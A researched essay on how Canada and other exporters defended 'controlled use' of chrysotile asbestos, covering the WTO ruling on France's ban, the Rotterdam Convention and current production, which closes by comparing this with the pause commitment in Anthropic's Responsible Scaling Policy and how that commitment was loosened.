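The Convention's ban on crocidolite did not affect Canada's mines, which produced only chrysotile. Year after year the ministry repeated the industry's arguments that chrysotile was less potent and that past working practices had been careless. In its review for 2003, the ministry cited a new study which found that Canadian chrysotile stayed in the lungs for a very short time and that cellulose, one of its main substitutes, stayed longer. A year later the ministry cited a meta-analysis from 2000 for the claim that chrysotile's cancer risk was 10 to 500 times lower than that of amphiboles.

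The governments of Quebec and Canada also gathered expert support, bringing 31 scientists from seven countries to a workshop in Montreal in September 1997. According to Perron and Morel-à-l'Huissier, the scientists confirmed that chrysotile was the least potent asbestos fibre and that there was "low risk associated with its usage".

France's national medical research institute, INSERM, had concluded otherwise in 1996. It found that lung cancer deaths rose as much among people exposed to chrysotile alone as among those exposed to amphiboles or a mixture, and that there was an "indisputable" excess of mesothelioma among people who had worked with fibre sold as chrysotile. The French government announced its change of policy the day after the report came out.

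Canada had a panel of experts, hired by the Royal Society of Canada, review the INSERM report. The panel saw no new data that would justify a change in policy on chrysotile. It also thought INSERM had overestimated the risk to the French population, mainly because INSERM lacked realistic exposure data. However, the European Communities (EC), which defended France's ban at the WTO, pointed out that the panel accepted that regulators use INSERM's type of model, in which risk is proportional to dose, with no safe threshold. So part of the disagreement was about how much dust people in France had breathed.

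The Collegium Ramazzini (2010), an international society of occupational health specialists, stated that all forms of asbestos cause asbestosis, mesothelioma and lung cancer, and that scientists overwhelmingly agree that no level of exposure is safe. Some forms could still be much more potent than others. If chrysotile were a tenth as dangerous as an amphibole, fibre for fibre, a worker who breathed ten times as much of it would run the same risk. Someone has to measure the dust in a particular cement plant to know whether it is safe, and then act on the result.

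### The supply clause

The chrysotile producers and exporters of Brazil, Canada, Swaziland and Zimbabwe signed their voluntary policy, the "Responsible Use of Chrysotile", in late 1995 and early 1996, following a meeting in 1994. The ministry's review for 1996 gives its "ultimate objective" as supplying chrysotile only to users who met one of two conditions:

1. They complied with their own national regulations.
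2. They had submitted a written commitment, with an action plan, to come into full compliance with those regulations.

In 1996 the four countries produced about 42% of the world's chrysotile, so a customer they refused could still have bought it from Russia, Kazakhstan or China. South Africa's producers joined in January 1998 and Russia's on 3 February 2000. These additions raised the share to about 70%, based on the production figures in the ministry's review for 1999.

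Under the exporters' clause, a plant that broke its own country's rules did not qualify for supply unless it submitted an action plan. A cement plant with 1.5 fibres per cubic centimetre of air would qualify in a country with a limit of 2, but would need an action plan in a country with a limit of 1. In a country with no limit, a plant with 20 times as much dust would also qualify. The clause therefore did the least for workers in countries with the weakest legal protection.

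Canada described the policy to the WTO in slightly stricter terms, saying it aimed to sell only to businesses that abide by "the national regulations required to meet the international standards". Under that wording, sales to a country without such regulations might have been ruled out. But the ministry's reviews from 1996 to 2003 refer only to users' compliance with "their respective national regulations".

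The reviews do not name anyone to judge compliance. The EC found more detail in an Asbestos Institute manual, which described an agreement among producers, exporters and the manufacturers who bought the fibre. The manufacturers agreed to follow rules that protected their employees and, in particular, to prohibit cutting asbestos cement on building sites. If a manufacturer broke the agreement, the sellers were to stop supplying it after consultation with the national authorities. The sellers would have had to refuse a customer and lose the income, relying on information from the customer or from officials who had so far let the plant operate.

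A seller could also keep supplying a customer in breach if the customer had filed an action plan. The ministry mentions no deadline for completing a plan and no penalty for missing one. A plan could still be a sensible way to bring a plant up to standard, because ventilation takes time to install and a supplier that leaves at once loses its influence.

The Canadian government at first only considered backing the policy, but on 3 March 1997 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Canadian producers. According to Perron and Morel-à-l'Huissier, the memorandum committed it to help the industry encourage governments in importing countries to endorse the policy and "to develop appropriate regulations where they do not already exist". The government thus acknowledged that some importing countries lacked adequate rules. It did not promise to withhold exports until they had them, and the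 ministry's account of the memorandum includes no power to stop a shipment.

The clause could still have done some good. An asbestos-cement factory cannot run without fibre, so its owner might have feared losing supply more than a small fine from an overworked inspectorate. Exporters could also apply this pressure in countries where Canadian law had no force. But the pressure depended on customers believing that exporters would cut off their supply.

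### Whether any customer lost its supply

None of the ministry's reviews for 1996 to 1999, 2003 or 2004 mentions a customer that lost its supply for failing to comply, and neither does the Chrysotile Institute's 2012 account of its work. The reviews explain changes in exports country by country, so they would have been a natural place to report such a case.

| Year | Canadian chrysotile exports (tonnes) |
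|---|---|
| 1990 | 649,485 |
| 1994 | 531,353 |
| 1995 | 509,575 |
| 1996 | 504,007 |
| 1997 | 430,242 |
| 1998 | 319,430 |
| 1999 | 332,406 |
| 2000 | 315,326 |
| 2001 | 272,316 |
| 2002 | 235,138 |

Exports fell by more than half between 1996 and 2002, but the ministry gave commercial and political reasons. In its review for 1998, it blamed European bans and, above all, the Asian financial crisis, which cut exports to Asia by 39% from their 1996 level. In 1999 Cuba was buying less from Canada because it was turning to Russian fibre, and Mexican demand fell partly because companies were switching to substitutes. By 2003 the ministry was citing new restrictions in customer countries and competitors with low costs or devalued currencies.

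Exports to France come closest to testing the policy. The EC argued that exporters would have stopped supplying France if they had applied the Institute's manual rigorously. The manual relied on factories to make cement products to measure so that nobody would need to cut them on site, and French manufacturers had not adopted this practice. Canada still exported about 30,000 tonnes of asbestos to France in 1995 and 13,900 tonnes in 1996, the first full year of the policy. In 1997 it exported 21 tonnes, because France's ban had taken effect on 1 January.

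Canada replied that the EC had confused responsible use, a voluntary initiative by producers, with controlled use, a regulatory system of which responsible use was only one part. The distinction is fair, but it did not answer the point about France, and Canada did not name a customer that the exporters had refused to supply.

Exporters may have refused a customer without publicizing it, or an action plan may have brought a customer into compliance before anyone had to stop a shipment. Even so, the lack of a reported case is significant, because Canada was defending controlled use at the WTO and lobbying against a ban in Britain in those years, and a customer refused on safety grounds would have been a useful example.

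Canadian mines did stop work in this period, but for other reasons. LAB Chrysotile, the largest producer, closed its British Canadian mine in November 1997 when the reserves ran out. In 1998 it shut its two remaining mines for a combined 24 weeks, and its competitor J.M. Asbestos also closed the Jeffrey mine from time to time because demand had fallen. Meanwhile, J.M. Asbestos was building an underground mine that could produce 250,000 tonnes a year until 2020, and in October 1998 the Quebec government guaranteed 70% of a $65 million loan for the project.

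The ministry's later reviews omit the supply clause. The 2004 review refers only to "the voluntary actions of all major exporters and importers". It defines safe use as reducing risk below the level at which anyone could detect chrysotile-related disease, a standard that is easiest to meet where few people look for the disease.

### Dust in importing countries and in Quebec

Even if exporters never stopped supplying a customer, they could have improved conditions in their customers' factories through training and persuasion. In September 1997 Canada announced a three-year training programme for importing countries costing $250,000, or about $83,000 a year. Its chrysotile exports that year were worth $258 million. The Institute ran seminars or training sessions in nine countries in 1998, including India, Mexico and Thailand, and visited 11 countries in 1999. By its own count, it had carried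 out activities in more than 60 countries by 2012, including work on ventilation, dust control and medical monitoring.

These figures measure effort, not workers' exposure. Perron and Morel-à-l'Huissier mention that the Institute also surveyed dust controls in importing countries before a 1997 conference, but they report no results. In 2012, some 16 years after the exporters had adopted the aim of supplying only compliant users, the Institute wrote that it was possible to work safely in the large factories that used Quebec's fibre. It conceded that some countries and some plants, especially small ones, still needed to improve.

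India was the most important case. It bought about 43,000 tonnes of Canadian chrysotile in 1996 and about 64,000 in 2004, when it took roughly a third of Canada's exports. The ministry reported that India had set a limit of 0.5 fibres per cubic centimetre inside factories, half of what Quebec allowed, and that the Indian industry was installing automatic equipment and working to eliminate the opening of fibre bags by hand. So eight years or more after the exporters signed their policy, some workers in Canada's largest market were still opening bags by hand. This fell far short of the modern, enclosed process that the doctrine of controlled use describes, though it does not prove a breach of Indian law.

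Britain had a much older inspectorate and had imposed a numerical limit in 1969, but a 1996 study by its national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, still found an excess of mesothelioma among asbestos workers who had started after that date. Canada objected that the 1969 rules were lax by modern standards, allowing 2 fibres per cubic centimetre with peaks of up to 12, and that factories had needed time to replace old equipment. This is a good objection to using the study against a limit of 0.1 or 0.5, but it does less to defend a supply policy that accepted any national limit, including one of 2.

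Exposure was also easiest to control in factories. About 90% of the world's chrysotile went into asbestos cement, which builders then cut, drilled, repaired and eventually demolished. The EC cited 1995 research by Julian Peto and colleagues, in which 95% of mesothelioma cases in England and Wales occurred in occupations that controlled-use policies did not cover. According to the EC, a roofer who used a grinder to repair asbestos-cement sheets outdoors could be exposed to 41 fibres per cubic centimetre, 410 times the French limit. It reported that even a worker who used a handsaw in accordance with the international standard for cutting asbestos cement was exposed to 30 times that limit.

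Canada answered that factories could cut and drill pipes before delivery and that the standard discouraged high-speed tools without dust extraction. Both measures would reduce exposure. But the policy gave exporters influence over manufacturers, who had no authority over roofers handling their products years later. Canada itself said the Institute's manual was only for producers and did not discuss working methods on construction sites.

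Quebec itself had detailed rules. In the early 1990s it lowered its limit for chrysotile to 1 fibre per cubic centimetre, and its construction code required stricter precautions for dustier jobs. Canada told the WTO that inspectors monitored compliance closely. But Quebec's limit was ten times the American one. Under OSHA's model, exposure at Quebec's limit for 45 years would cause roughly 33 cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. The true figure may well be lower for chrysotile, but workers could still face a substantial risk even when Quebec's rules were fully followed.

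Evidence of disease in Quebec pointed to the same weakness as in Britain. The EC cited a study by the province's health and safety commission that found mesothelioma had increased since 1967, mostly among maintenance workers. Another study, by Jack Siemiatycki in Montreal, looked mainly at people who worked with materials containing asbestos and found excess lung cancer and a mesothelioma risk 4.4 to 14.6 times normal. Most of these people must have been exposed long before Canada adopted controlled use, so the studies cannot show how well it worked, but they do show that the danger extended to trades that a mining company could not supervise.

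In June 2002 the Quebec government adopted a policy to increase the use of chrysotile at home. According to Natural Resources Canada (2002), the aim was to silence critics who accused the province of producing the fibre only for export. The policy had little visible effect, and two years later Canada was still exporting nearly all the chrysotile it produced.

The full consequences for importing countries will take decades to appear. Australia's Asbestos and Silica Safety and Eradication Agency says in its *Chrysotile Asbestos factsheet* (2025) that attempts to play down chrysotile's danger have led some low- and middle-income countries to keep mining it and using it in buildings. The agency expects deaths from mesothelioma and other asbestos cancers to keep rising in those countries.

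### The end of Canadian mining

As late as 2008, every major party in Quebec and in the federal parliament supported the industry. That year a group planned a meeting in Thetford Mines, one of the two mining towns, to found an organisation for asbestos victims. Ruff recounts that politicians, union leaders and business leaders held a press conference to warn "anti-chrysotile militants" to stay away, and the group cancelled the meeting. Pierre Gosselin, a researcher at Quebec's National Public Health Institute, said in 2009 that criticism of asbestos had long been taboo in the province.

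In January 2009, two Quebec health experts joined a public appeal to the prime minister to cancel $750,000 of federal funding for the Chrysotile Institute. That September, 15 prominent scientists called in *La Presse*, the province's largest newspaper, for an end to asbestos mining and exports. When Quebec's premier, Jean Charest, led a trade mission to India in January 2010, he refused to meet asbestos victims there. The journalists travelling with him did meet them, and Quebec's voters could see on television some of the people whom the responsible-use policy was supposed to protect.

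The decisive dispute was over a $58 million loan that the owners of the Jeffrey mine wanted from the province to finance its expansion. All 16 of the Quebec government's directors of public health opposed the loan, warning that more mining and use would bring more disease to workers and the public. Charest's government granted it in June 2012. In September the Parti Québécois won power with a minority government and cancelled the loan. Canada's last two asbestos mines closed in 2011–12.

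On 14 September 2012, the federal government dropped its opposition to listing chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty that requires exporters to warn importing countries about hazardous materials. Medical Xpress' *Canada to stop opposing asbestos hazard listing* (2012) called the decision a blow to a "dying" industry.

Ruff credits the campaign by scientists, activists and victims with defeating the industry. The campaign was certainly important in turning politicians against the loan, but the industry was already weak. The company that ran the Jeffrey mine had sought protection from its creditors in October 2002, after demand collapsed and the costs of the underground mine rose. By 2004 Canadian producers were struggling with high production and transport costs and a strong dollar. Competition and foreign bans had left the mine dependent on public money, which the campaign helped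 to take away.

In December 2016 the federal government announced that it would ban asbestos by 2018. All of Canada's asbestos mines had closed before the ban came.

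## The WTO ruling on controlled use and the trade that continued

In October 1998, long before its own mines closed, Canada asked the WTO to set up a panel to rule on France's asbestos ban. It argued that controlled use would protect the French just as well and restrict trade less. The EC defended the ban on France's behalf, and Brazil and Zimbabwe, which also exported chrysotile, took part as third parties.

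### France's ban and the evidence for it

The French decree, whose main articles the WTO's Appellate Body report reproduces, took effect on 1 January 1997. It prohibited anyone from making, importing or selling any type of asbestos or any product containing it. It also prohibited exports, so French manufacturers could not switch to selling abroad. The main exceptions were for existing chrysotile products with no substitute that was both less dangerous to workers and technically safe. Ministers had to review the list of exceptions every year. Under controlled use, by contrast, a product stays on sale even if a safer substitute exists, unless somebody shows that people cannot handle it safely.

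The government relied on INSERM's 1996 review, which had found excess cancer among people exposed to chrysotile alone. Brazil attacked the review at length in its submission to the WTO panel, saying the government had commissioned it as scientific "cover" for a decision it had already taken. Brazil also said that INSERM had done no original research and had described its own figures as "plausible, though uncertain, estimates". It objected that INSERM had taken its data from people who breathed heavy dust decades earlier, often from amphiboles, and had not studied modern chrysotile products. INSERM had also, Brazil said, begun to examine the substitutes only after the ban was in force.

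France changed its policy the day after INSERM's report came out, so the government had probably made up its mind beforehand, but the report could still be right. The Royal Society of Canada's panel made a more careful criticism, that INSERM overestimated the risk. That criticism concerns the size of the estimate and does not settle whether low exposures to chrysotile cause any cancer.

Brazil argued that everyone breathes a few asbestos fibres but only people with intense and prolonged exposure fall ill, so there must be a safe threshold. It cited a study by Iwatsubo and colleagues as showing no increased risk of mesothelioma up to 0.5 fibre-years. Even if Brazil read the study correctly, this is a very small dose, which someone working at France's limit of 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre would reach in five years.

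### Canada's case

Under WTO rules, a government may not treat imports less favourably than "like" domestic products, except through measures "necessary" to protect human life or health. A ban is not "necessary" if the government could reasonably be expected to use another measure that meets the same health objective and restricts trade less. Canada argued that controlled use was such a measure.

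Canada used "controlled use" to mean special tools, dense products that hold their fibres, breathing protection, and the cleaning of equipment and work clothes. The WTO panel recorded that Canada repeated the industry's argument that the danger lay in past uses. Canada supported this with OSHA's average exposures for workers whose employers had introduced controls. These were about 0.0025 fibres per cubic centimetre for people handling asbestos-cement pipes, 0.0073 for those handling cement sheets, and 0.0029 for mechanics working on brakes and similar parts. All three are less than a tenth of France's limit.

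The EC's figure for a roofer who repaired cement sheets with a grinder was 41 fibres, more than 5,000 times Canada's average for people handling the same kind of product. The figures could both be accurate, in which case a roofer's safety would depend almost entirely on the choice of tools and precautions. The practical question for the panel was how many roofers would choose safe ones.

### What the experts told the panel

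The panel consulted four scientists, including the Australian pathologist Douglas Henderson and Peter Infante from the United States. They agreed that nobody had found a level of exposure to chrysotile below which it caused no cancer. They confirmed that decades of heavy use had moved the risk from mines and factories to the trades that later handled the products, and to the general public. France had several hundred thousand building workers and an unknown number of people doing their own repairs.

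The panel accepted that controlled use could probably succeed in mining and manufacturing, and when contractors removed and destroyed old material. The difficulty lay in the years between, when other people cut, drilled and repaired the products. Building workers move from site to site, and some have little training. No inspection system covers undeclared workers or amateurs. Bystanders and even spouses can breathe the dust. A cement sheet can stay in place for a very long time, and each repair is another chance for exposure. The panel concluded that controlled use could meet France's objectives only if nobody outside mining and processing ever handled the products.

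The panel noted that the experts' comments on building sites related to places with a level of development and administrative resources similar to France's. It also said that France could not rely on mere inconvenience, because a country with advanced labour laws could be expected to spend money on enforcing them. If building sites were too hard to control even assuming that spending, they were probably harder to control in the poorer countries that were by then buying most of Canada's fibre.

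Canada also relied on international standards for handling asbestos. The panel found that these gave less protection than France's own rules had before the ban. To keep exposure down to 0.1 fibres, an employer would have to limit the number of workers and contain the product completely, which few industries could do. Infante, citing OSHA, said a significant risk would remain even then. Henderson said nobody could guarantee that concentrations would never go above 0.1.

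Henderson described a form of controlled use that he thought defensible. Governments could restrict chrysotile to a few well-defined applications and to small, specialised groups of workers who could be trained properly, much as they do with nuclear fuel. His proposal would have excluded building products and brakes. It would have saved very little of the industry, since most chrysotile went into asbestos cement.

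The experts and Canada still disagreed about chrysotile's potency. Canada stressed that the lungs clear chrysotile quickly, and cited estimates that half of it is gone within 90 to 110 days, or even within ten. Henderson cited a study of Quebec miners and millers in which the longer chrysotile fibres had a half-life of eight years. He was also satisfied that the main substitutes were safer. Most polyvinyl alcohol fibres, for example, are too thick to inhale deeply, and manufacturers can choose the dimensions of synthetic fibres, whereas chrysotile naturally splits into fine ones. But he doubted that the panel could settle the scientific controversy, or that anyone would in the foreseeable future. He considered it enough that, according to a substantial body of independent medical opinion, the risk justified a ban or something close to it.

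In its September 2000 report, the panel concluded that controlled use was neither effective nor reasonably available, at least for the building sector and for amateurs, and that the health exception therefore covered France's ban.

### The appeal

Canada appealed in October 2000. The WTO's Appellate Body published its decision on 12 March 2001, rejecting all four of Canada's arguments against the finding that the ban was necessary.

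Canada first disputed the scientific evidence. The Appellate Body answered that weighing evidence was the panel's job, and that all four experts had agreed that chrysotile-cement products were a risk to health. Canada also complained that the experts knew too little about controlled use. But the panel had announced from the start that it wanted advice on that subject, and Canada had not objected to any of the experts when the panel chose them.

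Canada also argued that the panel should have quantified the risk. The Appellate Body held that a government may assess a risk qualitatively, and may in good faith follow a respected scientific opinion even if most scientists disagree with it. France's case therefore did not depend on the accuracy of INSERM's estimate of deaths.

In its third argument, Canada objected to the panel's view that France's ban aimed to "halt" the spread of asbestos-related health risks, since the substitutes carried risks too. The Appellate Body replied that each WTO member has the right to choose its level of health protection, and that a country could legitimately stop the spread of a highly dangerous product and allow a less dangerous one in its place.

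This answer also largely ruled out controlled use as an alternative. Since France had chosen to halt the risk, it could not reasonably be expected to adopt a measure that would continue "the very risk" it wanted to stop. A rule that permits some exposure to a substance with no known safe level will always fail that test, however well employers follow it. In this respect the decision rested more on France's freedom to set its own goal than on the merits of controlled use.

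The Appellate Body also relied on the panel's factual findings, which are more damaging to the doctrine of controlled use. Canada had strong reason to present its best evidence, but the panel still found that the effectiveness of controlled use in general "remains to be demonstrated".

The Appellate Body disagreed with the panel about whether chrysotile and its substitutes were "like" products. The panel had considered health risks irrelevant to that comparison and found the products alike, so it ruled that the ban discriminated against Canada before excusing it on health grounds. The Appellate Body held that a tendency to cause cancer is a highly significant physical difference, and that Canada had not proved the products alike. One of its three members would have declared them definitely unlike, calling the evidence that chrysotile causes cancer "practically overwhelming".

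### What the ruling left open

The ruling allowed France to ban asbestos but did not require any country to do so. A government that accepted more risk could still allow chrysotile use under an exposure limit, and exporters could still supply it. The panel considered whether a reasonable official might doubt that controlled use would work in France, not whether every official should. The Appellate Body found that the WTO agreement on technical standards applied to the decree, but it did not rule on Canada's separate claims under that agreement.

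The ruling was still a significant loss for Canada. According to a 2000 news report carried by Global Policy Forum, Canada had hoped to use a victory to pressure the whole European Union, which had approved a ban to take effect in 2005. After the ruling, an exporter had little prospect of defeating a similar ban through the WTO.

### The Rotterdam Convention

The ruling was most useful to governments that already wanted a ban. For importing countries with few specialists, the more relevant treaty is the Rotterdam Convention, which came into force in 2004 and now has 167 parties. When the parties add a chemical to the convention's list, importing governments receive information on its hazards and decide whether to accept shipments. Exporting countries have to respect those decisions, but listing does not itself ban the chemical.

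A committee of experts reviews each chemical, and it recommended listing chrysotile. The parties agreed in 2006 that chrysotile met all the criteria. But they can add a chemical only by consensus, so a single country can block a listing.

Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam spoke against listing chrysotile under the Rotterdam Convention in 2011 (Insurance Journal, 2011). Canada dropped its opposition in 2012, but other countries continued to oppose the listing. The Irish Times' *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* names seven countries accused of obstruction: Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Zimbabwe, India and Vietnam. A handful of countries blocked the listing again in 2017, which Arthur Frank of Drexel University called "the tyranny of the minority" in Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention's list of hazardous substances*.

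Supporters of listing tried to get round the rule in 2023. They proposed a new annex, binding only on countries that ratified it, for chemicals that had met the criteria but failed to win consensus. The amendment needed a three-quarters majority and narrowly missed it.

The parties took up chrysotile again on 7 May 2025, 19 years after they had agreed that it qualified for listing. Many supported the listing and six opposed it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), so the parties put it on the agenda of their next meeting.

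To end the deadlock, Kazakhstan proposed instead that the parties drop an item from the agenda if they had not settled it after three ordinary meetings. It argued that this would save time and avoid repeated reviews of outdated evidence, and that a country could reintroduce a chemical later with new data (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025, *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights*). Russia, Zimbabwe and several others wanted to discuss the proposal further, while the European Union, Australia, Japan and many small island states opposed it. A country could have removed a listing from the agenda by blocking it three times, and campaigners objected that this would reward obstruction. Colombia and others suggested holding a vote after three failed attempts. Kazakhstan's proposal was withdrawn.

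Opposition to listing is hard to reconcile with a belief in controlled use, which requires everyone who handles chrysotile to know that it is dangerous and take precautions. A listing would help spread that knowledge. Producers may fear that importers would treat a listing as a first step towards a ban. At the same meeting, opponents of listing the weedkiller acetochlor complained that private certification bodies already treated listed pesticides in much the same way. But for a chrysotile exporter, this fear amounts to expecting that some customers would stop buying once officially warned.

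### Brazil's ban and its export mine

Brazil had told the WTO that its experience showed chrysotile could be used safely. It described the Cana Brava mine, in the state of Goiás, as the only asbestos mine in the world certified to the international standard on environmental management, and praised its air filters. In November 2017 Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled that the extraction, sale and use of asbestos were unconstitutional.

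The country's only producer nevertheless kept operating under a court injunction until February 2019. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), the state of Goiás passed a law that July authorising the extraction and processing of asbestos for export, and the company resumed mining under it. The Supreme Federal Court confirmed its earlier judgment in February 2023, but the company continued to rely on the state law and sold 189,000 tonnes for export that year, the USGS reported in 2025.

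In August 2024 Goiás passed another law, which gives the company five years to stop mining and processing. But the five years begin only when the company and the state agree on a plan for closing the mine, and they had not done so by 30 September 2025, according to the USGS's 2026 edition. The company would lose nothing under this law by negotiating slowly. The USGS estimates that the company produced another 150,000 tonnes in 2025.

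Brazil was therefore in much the same position as Canada in its last years of mining, when Canada exported nearly all its fibre. The court's reasons for protecting Brazilians from asbestos apply equally to people who handle it in other countries, and the panel's doubts about controlled use on building sites apply there too.

### Russia, Kazakhstan and the miners of Asbest

Russia and Kazakhstan are now the doctrine's most important defenders, and they make much the same arguments as Canada did. The best evidence from their own industry comes from Asbest, a town in the Urals with the world's largest working asbestos mine. Researchers from the WHO's cancer agency and a Moscow institute followed 30,445 people who had worked in the mine or its mills for at least a year between 1975 and 2010. They estimated each person's exposure from job histories and from dust measurements going back to the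 1950s, which are better records than most older asbestos studies were based on. Joachim Schüz and colleagues published the main cancer results in 2024, covering deaths through 2015.

Among men, deaths from lung cancer rose with accumulated exposure to dust. The pattern for women was less clear. Of the roughly 11,000 workers who had died, 13 died of mesothelioma. The risk of dying from it was about 7.6 times as high among people with at least 80 fibre-years of exposure as in the least exposed group, but this figure is very imprecise because there were so few cases (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 49.5).

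Defenders of chrysotile can fairly point out that 13 deaths from mesothelioma is a small number for such a large workforce, and far fewer than one would expect from crocidolite. Some cases may be missing, since doctors can easily mistake mesothelioma for another cancer, but the count is consistent with chrysotile being less potent than the amphiboles, though not with it being harmless. A worker exposed to 2 fibres per cubic centimetre, the legal limit for chrysotile in Britain from 1969, accumulates 80 fibre-years in 40 years.

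The study is also about miners and millers, whose exposure is the easiest in the trade to control because they have one employer, fixed workplaces and regular dust measurements. Most builders who cut cement sheets made from the same fibre have none of these, and nobody has followed 30,000 of them for decades.

### How much asbestos the world still mines

In its latest figures, from February 2026, the USGS put world asbestos production in 2025 at 960,000 tonnes, all of it from four countries. The table shows these figures beside the USGS estimates for 2024, published a year earlier.

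| Country | 2024, first estimate (tonnes) | 2024, revised (tonnes) | 2025, estimate (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 600,000 | 306,900 | 310,000 |
| China | 200,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Kazakhstan | 210,000 | 225,700 | 250,000 |
| Brazil | 160,000 | 166,890 | 150,000 |
| World (rounded) | 1,200,000 | 949,000 | 960,000 |

The reported halving of Russian asbestos production may not have happened. In *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain*, Kazan-Allen (2026), who campaigns for a worldwide ban and would have welcomed the fall, was told by an informed source that it was "a bit of a mirage". Newer data apparently showed Russia producing at its usual level, and world output much the same as over the past ten years. The source is anonymous, and the USGS's *Revision History for U.S. Geological Survey Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* (2026) shows no change to the asbestos figures up to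 27 May. But the price of Russian asbestos stayed between $480 and $500 a tonne from 2022 to 2025, which would be surprising if the largest supplier had halved its output. If Russia produced about 600,000 tonnes in 2025, the world total was about 1.25 million tonnes.

The trade is well below the 2 million tonnes a year of 2000, but the USGS expects demand to continue for the foreseeable future, especially for cement pipes, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia. The WTO panel thought controlled use was least likely to work for these products. Known fibre reserves of 150 million tonnes would last more than 150 years at the 2025 rate.

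### The American rule of 2024

The United States took much longer than France to ban chrysotile. Its Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a broad asbestos ban in 1989, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned it in 1991. Brazil cited that judgment to the WTO as evidence that a ban could not be justified scientifically.

In March 2024 the EPA issued a new rule banning all remaining uses of chrysotile. Lawsuits, health fears and substitutes had already ended nearly all American use of asbestos, and consumption fell from a peak of 803,000 tonnes in 1973 to about 110 tonnes in 2024. The only American industry still buying raw fibre was chlorine and caustic soda production, which used it as a filter in electrolytic cells. The rule stopped imports of fibre in May 2024 and gave the eight remaining plants time to convert. Most have until 2029 and the last until 2036,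 and one government nuclear site may use asbestos gaskets until 2037.

The rule has survived so far. In July 2025 the EPA abandoned an attempt to reconsider it. Chemical industry associations had challenged the rule in court as too strict, while a union and several public health groups had challenged it as too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. In *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026) wrote that none of the challengers had shown a right to sue, so the court did not consider whether the ban was justified. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, calls the rule the first asbestos ban under the country's chemicals law to survive a legal challenge.

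This leaves the ban less secure than a win on the merits would have. Another panel of the same court had recently struck down a similar EPA rule after considering its substance, and Engelhardt expressly left the implications for later cases. The deadlines could also be extended. Olin, one of the few American companies that still used chrysotile, withdrew from the case in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Olin Drops Lawsuit Opposing EPA's Chrysotile Asbestos Rule* reports that it withdrew to concentrate on its request to the EPA for another two years.

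## Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

The asbestos exporters of the 1990s undertook to supply only compliant customers, but no one reported a case of them refusing a customer. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, began with a far more detailed commitment to stop. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to carry out the safety measures they required. The company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a page about the first version. On 24 February 2026 it dropped the promise and kept a much narrower one.

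### AI Safety Levels

The policy dealt with catastrophes that a model could directly cause and that would not happen without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

| Level | Models at this level | Main safeguards |
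|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program | None |
| ASL-2 | Show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be useful, such as Claude 2 | Security against opportunistic thieves; training to refuse harmful requests |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show low-level autonomy | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat and that states can defeat only at significant expense; testing by experts who try to extract dangerous help and fail |
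| ASL-4 and above | Anthropic would define these before it trained an ASL-3 model | To follow with the definition |

The clause required Anthropic to have the ASL-3 security measures in place before it trained an ASL-3 model, and the deployment measures in place before anyone used the model, including its own staff. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, during which customers would keep the models they already had.

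Developers cannot be sure in advance how capable a model will become, so the tests had to give early warning. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units. Anthropic aimed to design tests that the model would trigger at 100 units, and to repeat them after every fourfold increase. A model that stayed just below the trigger at 99 units would be tested again at 396, about a third below the danger point.

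If a model triggered a test and the security measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write a new test, update the policy and resume training. Otherwise it could not resume until it had defined the next level and put the security measures in place. If a model had already gone past the next level, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

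Anthropic set these levels itself, with advice from ARC Evals, the group now called METR. It also did most of the measuring.

### The exception for competitors

The first version allowed for one exception. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help the defence. It would do this only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

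Anthropic also refused to excuse its own models by pointing to those of other companies. It wrote that the catastrophic risk posed by other models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It would judge how much danger a model added by comparing it with search engines and textbooks, not with rival AI systems.

Anthropic widened the exception in version 2, which took effect on 15 October 2024. According to a footnote in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. It would acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

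The two versions differ on what Anthropic could do if a rival started selling a poorly guarded model that can help novices make a biological weapon. Under the first, Anthropic still had to hold back its own equivalent model until its protections were ready, unless the situation amounted to a global emergency. Under the second, Anthropic could weaken its requirements and release the model. Anthropic no longer had to consult governments first, and the rival could be an ordinary company.

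Version 2 was stricter in another respect. It required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, whereas the first version had relied on fixed tests. If Anthropic could not make that case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

Anthropic loosened other requirements. It allowed comprehensive testing to wait for six months of accumulated improvements instead of three, and it removed the sixfold safety margin. Anthropic (2026) disclosed on its policy page that, under the old rules, it had finished one round of tests three days late, had omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from other tests, and had not designed the tests in one field to provide the margin. It judged that none of this had caused more than minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its lapses, which few companies do, but in two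 of these cases it responded partly by relaxing the rule.

### ASL-3 in practice

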